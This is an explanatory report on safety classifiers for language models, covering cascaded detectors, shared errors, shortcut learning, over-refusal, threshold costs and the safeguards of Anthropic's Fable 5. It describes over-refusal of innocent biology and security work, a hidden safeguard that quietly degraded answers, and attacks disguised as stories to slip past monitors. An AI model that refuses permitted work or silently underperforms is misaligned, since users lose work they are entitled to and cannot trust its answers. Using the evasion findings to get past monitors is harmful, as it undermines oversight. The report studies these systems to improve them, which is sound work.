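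Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a miss. This error was 2.64% for their selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. If the probe had sent a random 8% of prompts to Flash, the expected error would have been about 2.59%, barely better than the probe alone. They report that sending the most uncertain 8% reduced the error below that of Flash alone.

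A cascade can outperform both of its parts if they make different mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged about twice as many short hard negatives as the probe, while the probe missed about twice as many attacks spread over several turns as Flash. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, probably because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable.

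The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% intervals overlap for most of the settings Kramár and colleagues compared. They also drew the curve by plotting test-data results at different thresholds, which can favor the cascade. The share of prompts escalated is unclear too, because the main text gives 8% and an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The paper also reports a cascade with lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would fit an escalation rate of about 2%.

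The evidence that the cascade roughly matches Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of its cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Both stages still miss disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Flash can't correct the probe's misses if the rewritten prompts score below the lower threshold.

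### When both checks make the same mistake

A second detector adds little recall if it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose one attack in five uses a disguise that no available detector recognizes, and each detector catches 87.5% of the others. Each detector's overall recall is 70%, as in the first example, but the "either" rule reaches 79% instead of 91%. Adding more detectors of the same kind cannot raise recall above 80%.

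OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest a large overlap of this kind. The company tested its monitoring system on difficult examples and reported recall for users' prompts, for the model's responses and overall.

| Subject | Prompts | Responses | Overall | Expected overall if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

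OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the overall figures, but each is higher than the figure for either check alone, so OpenAI probably counted a case as caught if either check flagged it. If so, checking the response caught only about 23% of the cybersecurity cases that checking the prompt had missed, compared with 80% of all cases. OpenAI gives no precision or false-positive rate for these tests, so we can't tell how many more false positives came with the extra recall.

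*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model will read) partly overlap in their errors. The detectors made different errors on many inputs, so choosing a detector for each input could help. However, missed attacks were most concentrated in one category of hidden, tricky instructions. In such a case, the average correlation between the detectors' errors could be low even though one kind of attack gets past most of the detectors.

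Attackers also look for gaps that detectors share. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found attacks that worked on many different cyber requests. It often found them within hours. OpenAI had given the testers information that ordinary attackers lack, including the second-stage monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block the attacks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

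Shared mistakes on innocent requests are just as important, because a second check improves precision only if it clears requests that the first wrongly flagged. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores from another Anthropic classifier. If that classifier treated a kind of routine laboratory work as dangerous, the probe could learn to do the same, and a second stage trained on similar labels might flag the same requests again.

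Combining two detectors, even very different ones, can't supply information that both lack. For example, a second classifier that reads only the text, however capable, can't distinguish an attacker from professionals who send exactly the same request.

Human reviewers have the same problem if they see only the text. Where enough reviewers are available, asking several would even out disagreements like those Ferrao and colleagues found, but it wouldn't reveal whether the user has permission to test a particular network.

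A second check can use information from outside the conversation. When an account's activity reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may send the account for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. It considers patterns such as repeated attempts to combine exploits. It also lets verified security and biology professionals do some work that its system would otherwise block. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so that a flag leads to action against one person instead of the whole company. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against accounts is imprecise and that its automated systems may still flag valuable defensive work.

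## Innocent requests that look harmful

Most innocent requests are easy to recognize, so a small group of difficult ones can cause a large share of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues measured Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-positive rate at 0.3% on ordinary coding prompts and 14% on hard negatives, which are innocent prompts that look harmful. At those rates, hard negatives would cause about half of all false alarms even if they made up only 2% of innocent prompts.

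### Five causes of false positives

Innocent requests look harmful for different reasons, and a better model can fix only some of them.

| Cause | Harmless example | What would prevent the false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words with an ordinary meaning | "How do I kill a Python process?" | A better model |
| A sensitive topic discussed innocently | "How do hospitals dispose of hazardous waste?" | A better model and clear rules |
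| Defensive or professional work | "Does my company's server have this known flaw?" | A better model in some cases, proof of who is asking in others |
| Fiction and quotation | "Translate this threatening letter I received." | A better model, preferably one that also reads the reply |
| A purpose that the text doesn't reveal | "Find the security flaws in this code." | Information from outside the text |

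A classifier needs only a grasp of everyday language to recognize that killing a process means stopping a program. Sensitive topics require more knowledge, because the classifier has to distinguish answers that would help someone cause harm from those that only explain textbook material. It also needs clear rules, since even an expert can't apply a vague policy consistently.

The reply to a request for fiction often shows whether the request was harmful. A crime novel may need a poisoning but not a working recipe, so a classifier that reads the finished scene can flag it only if it contains a working recipe. The same check can catch people who use a story to disguise a harmful request.

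Requests for professional work are harder to judge. A security engineer can explain that a server belongs to their employer, and a better model can take that into account, but an attacker can make the same claim.

Operators also block some innocent requests on purpose. Anthropic set a safety margin for Fable 5, and even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would block the innocent requests within it.

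### How classifiers learn shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a request harmful. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains how training data for defenses against prompt injection encourage shortcuts. Certain trigger words are common in the attacks but rare in the innocent examples. Security tasks, such as checking a user's permissions, also appear mostly among the attacks. Training therefore rewards a classifier for reacting to those words and that topic.

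Suppose the word "exploit" appears in 30% of harmful training examples and 0.3% of innocent ones. A classifier that relies on the word multiplies the odds of harm by 100 whenever it appears. If security professionals also use the word in 30% of their requests, it is no evidence that a particular security request is malicious, but the classifier still multiplies the odds by 100.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation probes learn shortcuts like this. They trained each probe on one set of malicious prompts and one set of innocent ones, using the internal state at the last token of the model's last layer. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets.

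They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. Across seven models and two training sets, recall ranged from 0% to 31% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43% on AdvBench. The false-positive rate on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, ranged from 5% to 21%. In nine of the 14 combinations, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's innocent instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests. A badly placed threshold probably doesn't fully explain this, because a probe that ranked requests usefully would normally flag a larger share of the harmful ones than of the innocent ones at any threshold.

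A much simpler classifier, which only counted words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original pairs of datasets, and above 95% on most of them. The datasets were therefore easy to tell apart without understanding the requests.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious prompts with harmless ones of the same length and grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three models flagged 74% to 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts. After GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions, the same probes flagged only 0.2% to 17% of them. Both sets were harmless, so the probes were mostly reacting to the phrasing.

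Individual words mattered too. On the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in ordinary ways, the false-positive rate was 40% to 80%.

These probes could use unusually easy shortcuts because each was trained on only one malicious dataset and one innocent one. A probe trained on more varied examples might do much better. But the experiments strongly suggest that a near-perfect score on two such datasets is little evidence that a probe detects harm.

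Larger systems can have the same weakness. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a reasoning model that had learned to refuse harmful requests through reinforcement learning. The model refused 148 of 150 harmful prompts and 142 of 150 innocent prompts that kept the same sensitive words but had a different goal, such as education or defensive programming. The likelihood ratio of a refusal on this test is only about 1.04.

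Shortcuts can also cause misses. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines one in guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Wording typical of a refusal can lead a guard model to classify a harmful reply as safe.

### When the innocent prompts in a test are too easy

A test can hide a shortcut if its innocent prompts differ from the harmful ones in some way unrelated to harm. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found a large effect of this kind. They measured how uncertain a language model is about the next token as it reads a prompt. The measure is entropy:

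H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, estimated from an intermediate layer, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The entropy H is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. Monotonicity, one of the scores tested, is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

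The table gives the average AUROC of this score on three sets of harmful prompts. Only the innocent prompts differ between the rows.

| Innocent prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats and innocent prompts from WildJailbreak | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Policy-sensitive prompts from JailbreakBench | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the harmful prompts and the policy-sensitive ones. But overlap alone would bring the AUROC down to about 0.5, and these values are lower. On one harmful dataset, Llama's AUROC was 0.09, so an innocent prompt scored as more harmful than a harmful one 91% of the time. The score separates those two datasets well, but in the wrong direction, so it probably measures something other than harm.

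On Llama, the highest entropy at the first layer separated the easier datasets with an AUROC of 0.93, although the model has barely processed the text at that point. This result could partly reflect differences in prompt length, because a maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with prompt length to future work.

Some of JailbreakBench's labels are also debatable. It counts a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials as innocent, but many operators would want to flag that. Nikolenko and colleagues point out that most innocent traffic is routine, so the average user would see a smaller effect. The effect would fall mainly on people who ask about sensitive subjects.

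A threshold chosen on easy prompts can block many innocent requests that look harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a middle-layer probe had a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's innocent prompts.

### Over-refusal tests

Researchers call the rejection of innocent requests over-refusal and have built tests to measure it. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a test with 250 safe prompts. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a larger set of innocent prompts, written by language models, that chatbots tend to refuse.

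Recent guard models do well on XSTest. Arbiter, the model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), had a false-positive rate of 4.8%, far below the 40% to 80% of the probes that Wang and colleagues tested. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a rate of 4.0% for Arbiter's successor, LR-Guard, on a test of the same kind. If both figures come from the 250 prompts in XSTest, LR-Guard wrongly flagged two fewer prompts than Arbiter. XSTest can now barely distinguish the best guard models, and it mostly covers the easiest of the five causes.

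Ordinary benchmarks can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared defenses for diffusion language models, which refine a whole reply in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Two of the defenses refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding prompts, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small and older open model, on a sample of 400 OR-Bench prompts. Vicuna refused 16% of them without any safeguards. With a guard model added, 35% got no answer, and with all seven safeguards, 398 of the 400 (99.5%) got none. The prompts that at least one safeguard rejected when used alone made up only 90% of the sample. The additional failures came from interactions, since some safeguards change the prompt that the model and the other safeguards receive.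 An operator who adds up the false positives of individual safeguards can therefore underestimate the total.

### Telling the classifier what is allowed

One remedy for over-refusal is to write down what users may ask and train the classifier on examples of it. Anthropic did this for its original Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that defines restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes examples of both, and developers train the input and output classifiers on them.

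The early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version refused about 1.74%, and a version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The developers had expanded the list of permitted content, but they had also adjusted the thresholds and added more training data, so the expanded list doesn't account for the whole drop in refusals.

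Another experiment gives better evidence for the list. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples of permitted content, and included a general pool of innocent text both times. Adding the examples improved attack detection by more than 40%. The examples are meant to reduce false positives, but developers can use the better ROC curve to catch more attacks instead.

The list of permitted categories worked best when it was broad. Removing harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects or harmful requests unrelated to chemistry made the classifiers worse. The last group counted as permitted, even if it included a request for help with a bank robbery, because the classifiers only had to detect chemical weapons. In early experiments, the team also reduced false positives by finding categories that one version refused too often and adding them to the list for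 the next, though this process can fix only the mistakes that developers notice.

Classifiers built from a model already trained to avoid harm performed worse than those built from the same model before that training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution restricted only explosives relevant to chemical weapons.

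Expert questions remained a problem for the chemical-weapons version. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. At a fixed recall, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions, so a lack of chemistry knowledge probably caused some of the errors. However, the comparison used a recall of only 20%, so it doesn't show how many expert questions a large classifier would flag at a threshold low enough to catch most attacks.

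The classifiers also affected ordinary users. Of 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, which is about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic.

Anthropic has since replaced this design with the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, but the company still writes constitutions. In August 2026, rewriting the permitted uses in the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier helped cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

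### Matching harmful and innocent examples

Lists of permitted content don't guarantee that the innocent examples use the same words as the harmful ones, so developers can match the two sets in topic and vocabulary, as in SingProbe. In the earlier example, if "exploit" appears equally often in both sets, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the classifier has to rely on other evidence.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model from Astroware AI that uses this method throughout its training data. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one has an innocent counterpart with a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or medical care. The developers also add ordinary innocent prompts, because a classifier trained only on borderline cases could make mistakes on easy ones.

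The smaller version of HaloGuard has an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts across seven benchmarks. The larger version has a false-positive rate of 3.5%. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. The developers reviewed the errors and concluded that the benchmarks had mislabeled most of the prompts that HaloGuard appeared to miss, which fits the disagreement over labels that Ferrao and colleagues found.

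Training a classifier on matched pairs of harmful and innocent requests can lower its recall if the words they share are real evidence of harmful intent. In live traffic, attackers may use "exploit" more often than other users do, but the classifier ignores that difference.

The pairs can also create new shortcuts. If every innocent example mentions a class, a patient or a news story, a classifier may learn that such words make a request safe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* addresses a similar problem by matching several features at once. For each attack that uses special formatting, the training data include the same text without the attack, a harmless instruction with the same formatting, and the attack in plain text, so formatting alone can't predict the label.

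### How hard negatives can lower recall

Developers can penalize uneven scores on innocent exchanges, as He and colleagues did. They can also add hard negatives to the training data without matching each one to a harmful example. The second method is often the quickest response to complaints about false positives, but it can teach the classifier to miss attacks.

Suppose the training data contain H harmful and I innocent examples, and a developer adds K hard negatives. If h(x) is how common request x is among them, an ideal classifier learns these odds that x is harmful:

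new odds(x) = H × p(x | harmful) / [ I × p(x | innocent) + K × h(x) ]

The added term makes the denominator larger, so the odds can only fall or stay the same. They fall most for requests that look like the hard negatives, even when those requests are harmful.

For example, suppose that in 100 harmful and 20 innocent training examples, the user says the request is for a safety course, and the classifier has no other way to tell them apart. It estimates that all such requests have an 83% chance of being harmful and flags them at a threshold of 50%. Users complain, and the developer adds 400 innocent requests that mention a safety course to the training data. The estimate drops to 19%, and all such requests now pass.

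At first, the change lowers recall only slightly. If 1% of harmful requests mention a safety course, and the classifier misses all of these but catches 80% of the others, recall falls from about 80% to 79%. But attackers can copy the innocent wording. If half of harmful requests mention a safety course, recall drops to 40%. The false-positive rate stays the same, and a test set collected before the attackers adapted would still show a recall of 79%.

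A classifier can lose recall even when nobody adapts to it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares more and less explicit wordings of the same harmful requests. The model was more likely to answer the less explicit wordings, and its monitors were less likely to flag them. Karne therefore trained Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, on several wordings of each harmful request. Its recall on requests that the monitored model would answer rose from 24% to 98%, but it also flagged more harmless text.

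To reduce the false positives, Karne added hard negatives from an over-refusal benchmark. This undid all of the improvement on outside benchmarks, because the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of innocence. Writing harmless requests with the same range of explicitness as the harmful ones worked better. Indirect wording then appeared in both kinds of request, and recall on requests that the model would answer was 89%, still far above the original 24%.

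Hard negatives may also fix only the cases that developers thought of. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) added 419 innocent prompts containing security language to the training data of two prompt-injection detectors. The detectors stopped flagging similar test prompts, which followed recognizable templates. They still flagged innocent prompts from outside sources, which were closer to what real users write. Testing only on the templated prompts would have missed these remaining false positives.

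Hard negatives should resemble attacks, but they must also be innocent. Sharma and colleagues left out one group of supposedly innocent examples, written by a model that was generating attacks, because they were so close to the restricted categories that labeling them innocent would have added errors to the training data.

Raising the threshold instead can reduce recall even more. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tested a detector on innocent text that resembles prompt injection. Raising the threshold until the detector flagged only about 5% of this text reduced recall to 36.9% on one set of attacks. The scores of the attacks and the innocent lookalikes overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well. In that study, adding hard negatives to the training data did help the detector limit false positives and still find attacks, so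 they can be useful when the text contains other evidence of an attack.

### Judging the context

A classifier can also look at the rest of the conversation. Earlier messages may show that a user is writing a novel or fixing their own program.

More context can increase false positives. In *Beyond the Prompt*, a classifier that used internal states from the reply caught attacks that a prompt classifier missed, but it also increased refusals on XSTest, which the prompt classifier alone did not. The system that combined both scores refused 15.56% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 12.22% for the model alone. These percentages fit a sample of 180 prompts, so the combination added about six refusals.

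Context is also only as reliable as the person who provides it. An attacker can claim to be a nurse, invent an employer or spend several messages discussing a novel. A classifier that relies heavily on such context has the same weakness as one trained on the safety-course examples, while one that ignores it will keep flagging real nurses and novelists.

Information that is hard to fake avoids this problem. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives verified professionals access to models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

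## Choosing the threshold and what happens to a flagged request

Even with good training data and reliable context, some requests remain uncertain, so an operator has to decide how likely harm must be before the system acts. That decision depends on how much damage each kind of error does, which depends on how the system responds to a flag. Giving a user a slightly weaker answer hurts them much less than closing their account.

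### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, A the cost of a false alarm and B the cost of a miss. Flagging the request costs something only if it is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − q)A. Answering it costs something only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is qB. Flagging is cheaper when qB is greater than (1 − q)A, which rearranges to:

q > A / (A + B)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any request whose probability of harmful intent is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That includes a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent.

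The table applies the rule to the classifier in the million-request example, where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cutoff | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 49% | 0.12% | 29% |
| 100 | 1% | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 23% | 0.4% |

When one miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold with the lowest total loss wrongly flags about 66,700 requests and misses 67 harmful ones, a loss equivalent to about 134,000 false alarms. Almost 99% of its flags are false alarms. The earlier threshold of 3.09 has 32% precision, but its 536 misses raise the total loss to about 537,000. Low precision can therefore be rational. The cutoff applies to each request separately, so it sets a minimum for marginal precision, not for the average precision of all flags.

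### Problems with the rule

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and calibration is hard to check near 0.1%. If an operator reviews 3,000 requests, each with an estimated 0.1% probability of being harmful, the expected number of harmful requests is three. Finding exactly three would give a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.3% for the true rate, which extends well to either side of the cutoff. If reviewers also mislabeled 1% of the innocent requests, they would wrongly mark about 30 more as harmful.

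The estimates of harm are even harder to defend. In the table, changing the ratio from 100 to 10,000 raises the share of innocent requests flagged from 1.2% to 23%, and nobody can measure the harm from a missed bioweapons question precisely enough to choose between those ratios. At a ratio of one million, the system would flag 79% of innocent requests under the rule. Anyone who assumes that a catastrophe would be harmful enough can use the rule to justify blocking a whole field.

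Two corrections make the argument less extreme. The harm from a miss should include only the extra harm the answer makes possible, which is small if a search engine or another model would give the same help. The harm from a false alarm should include lost benefits, such as faster medical research. Anthropic says AI could do the most good in biology and medicine, but that misuse there could be catastrophic, so both A and B may be large.

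The rule also adds together harms to different people, since a miss mostly hurts the public and a false alarm hurts the user, such as a biologist, whose request was wrongly flagged. False alarms are also unevenly distributed among users. Someone whose work triggers the classifier every day may have to give up the product, which is worse than the same number of false alarms spread across thousands of users.

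Finally, people adapt to the threshold. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts against a classifier with 93% recall has about a 75% chance of getting at least one through. Innocent users also reword their requests. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. As more innocent users learn which wording passes, that wording becomes weaker evidence of intent.

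### Budgets and review queues

Many developers avoid estimating how much harm a missed request would do by setting a limit on false positives, such as 0.1% of ordinary requests, and then looking for the classifier with the highest recall within that limit. The limit is easy to test and protects ordinary users from an overcautious designer.

But a budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the million-request example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 118, which is optimal only if a miss is about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If just 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, the same budget would imply that a miss is about 850 times as bad. An operator who never calculates this figure may be accepting one they would reject.

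Human review capacity sets a different limit. If reviewers can read only 500 of the million requests, the operator should send them the 500 with the highest scores. In the example, that gives a recall of 30% and a precision of 59%. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, recall falls to 19%, even though the classifier is no worse.

A full queue can also leave very suspicious requests unread. If the queue holds 500 requests, one that just misses it has a 31% chance of being harmful. Following the cost rule would require many more reviewers, or an automated check on the requests they can't reach.

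### Google's error weights

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set thresholds using a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2.

The weights apply to rates, so one percentage point of false alarms counts ten times as much as one percentage point of misses. But ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, one percentage point of false alarms affects 999 times as many requests as one percentage point of misses. Under these weights, a single miss therefore counts about 100 times as much as a single false alarm.

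The same reasoning applies to hard negatives, which are innocent security questions. Their weight is 1/25 that of ordinary prompts, so a false alarm on either kind of request counts equally if hard negatives are 1/25 as common. But this weight affected only the final comparison of detectors. The data used to set the thresholds contained short ordinary prompts and short attacks but no hard negatives, so false alarms on hard negatives had no direct influence on the thresholds.

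The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the probes missed far too many, and raised the weight to 5. The table shows the results for the type of probe they selected.

| Error | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
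| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

If a million requests included 1,000 short attacks, the higher weight would catch about 81 more of them and add about 4,900 false alarms on ordinary prompts. That trade would be worthwhile if one missed attack were worse than about 60 false alarms. Part of the difference may come from the choice of training run.

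The weights also changed which detector ranked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no adjustable threshold, so its decisions were the same under both weightings. It had the lowest overall error when misses had a weight of 5, but the eighth lowest when they had a weight of 1. An attention probe that missed about 90% of long attacks rose from ninth place to joint third. A developer who reports only a weighted average could therefore make a detector with a serious weakness look good.

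Kramár and colleagues also tried strict limits on the false-positive rate, but abandoned them because a small change could push a probe over the limit and make its result jump, which made comparisons confusing.

### How the response changes the cost of an error

An operator can lower the cost of false alarms without changing the classifier, by choosing a milder response.

| Response | Effect on an innocent user | Effect on an attacker |
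|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no answer | Gets no answer, but can try again |
| Fallback | Gets a weaker model's answer | Gets only the help that the weaker model can give |
| Delayed review | Loses some privacy | Gets this answer, but may lose access later |
| Account suspension | Loses all access | Has to open another account |
| Verified access | Has to prove identity and purpose | Has to pass or evade the checks |

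If a response prevents only a share e of the harm, the cutoff becomes A / (A + eB). If refusing an innocent request does 1 unit of harm and refusing a harmful one prevents 1,000 units, the cutoff is about 0.1%. A fallback might do only 0.1 units of harm to an innocent user and still prevent 80% of the harm from a harmful request, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.0125%. In the million-request example, the best threshold would then raise the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 21%, but the total harm to innocent users would fall by more than two thirds because each false alarm does a tenth as much harm.

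Suspending an account requires much stronger evidence. If a wrongful suspension did 1,000 units of harm and a justified one prevented the same amount, the cutoff would be 50%. It could be lower in practice, because a suspension also prevents later requests.

Fallback can be disruptive. On Fable 5, Anthropic labels the weaker model's answer and keeps the user on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The original request is still in the conversation after switching back, so it may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a fallback. Companies that use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they set up a fallback themselves.

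Some false alarms also cost users money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output. (Distillation means training another model on Claude's outputs.) It says its false-positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026, which limits how many innocent users pay.

Delayed review requires storing conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days of data retention even for business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Some customers objected. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and by default leaves any human review to the customer.

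Verified access works differently because it lowers the probability that a request is harmful. If verification makes malicious users 100 times rarer, the same cost rule with a ratio of 1,000 reduces the false-positive rate in the example from 6.7% to 0.12%. Recall among verified users also falls, from 93% to 49%, so the operator depends on verification to keep attackers out. A weaker form of this approach uses the account's record. For its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, Anthropic combines classifier tuning with "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks.

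An operator can also restrict the task instead of the user. According to Help Net Security, Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification program can use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable, through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes.

### Visible and hidden responses

A safeguard can also act on a flagged request without telling the user. At launch, Fable 5 had one that subtly reduced the quality of answers about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

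After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard within days with a visible fallback. In an explanation quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

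The explanation is plausible, because each visible block shows an attacker which wording failed, and a developer may need a wider safety margin to compensate. But hiding the response makes each false alarm more harmful. Innocent users can't appeal, rephrase the request or switch to another product without knowing that anything happened. They also have reason to doubt every other answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes a similar objection from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

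### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. At launch, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later said waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is an average, so a biologist could see a fallback in every session while a programmer never sees one. The figure is also per session, and a session can contain many requests. If each session had ten independent requests, a rate of 5% per session would correspond to about 0.5% per request.

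Users soon complained that harmless requests were being flagged. Understanding AI's writer asked "What is protein?" and got a fallback, although the same question worked normally soon afterwards. Noqta (2026) reported that an immunologist had triggered a fallback by using the word "cancer". SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said the words "write secure code" were enough to get a request flagged. These cases show that the classifiers made obvious mistakes, but they don't show how often this happened.

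Independent evaluators provided better measurements, although the fallbacks complicated their work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI, another tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the system refused about 35% of tasks and could change models partway through. A separate log recorded the change, and evaluators had to search it to learn which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because of the data retention rule.

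The evaluators also had to decide how to score refusals. Counting a refusal as a failure shows what a user gets without a fallback, while including the fallback answers measures two models together. On the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% with fallbacks and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference comes from questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, about 38% of the total. For exam questions, then, fallback removed most of the harm from a false alarm. It helped less on the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, where the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

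The published evidence on misses was encouraging but didn't include recall on realistic traffic. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. The UK AI Security Institute did make progress toward one in a brief test. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques.

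Information Age's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public* describes a harder test by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, in which Fable 5 handed every turn of a multi-step hacking task to Opus 4.8. This result is evidence of high recall, but because the work was authorized, it is also evidence that flagging can hinder professionals. Anthropic's rule covers authorized work too, so the flags were correct under that rule.

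### Later changes to Fable 5

Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times since the launch.

| 2026 update | Reported effect on blocks | Rule about what users may do | Published evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | More false alarms in coding and debugging | No new permission | New classifier stops one reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| August, biology | About 85% fewer fallbacks | More everyday, educational and clinical questions allowed, dual-use research still restricted | Classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use content |
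| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Finding software vulnerabilities allowed, writing exploits still restricted | Testers found no critical-severity jailbreak |
| November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Penetration testing, exploits and most biology research still restricted | Company describes safeguards as equally robust |

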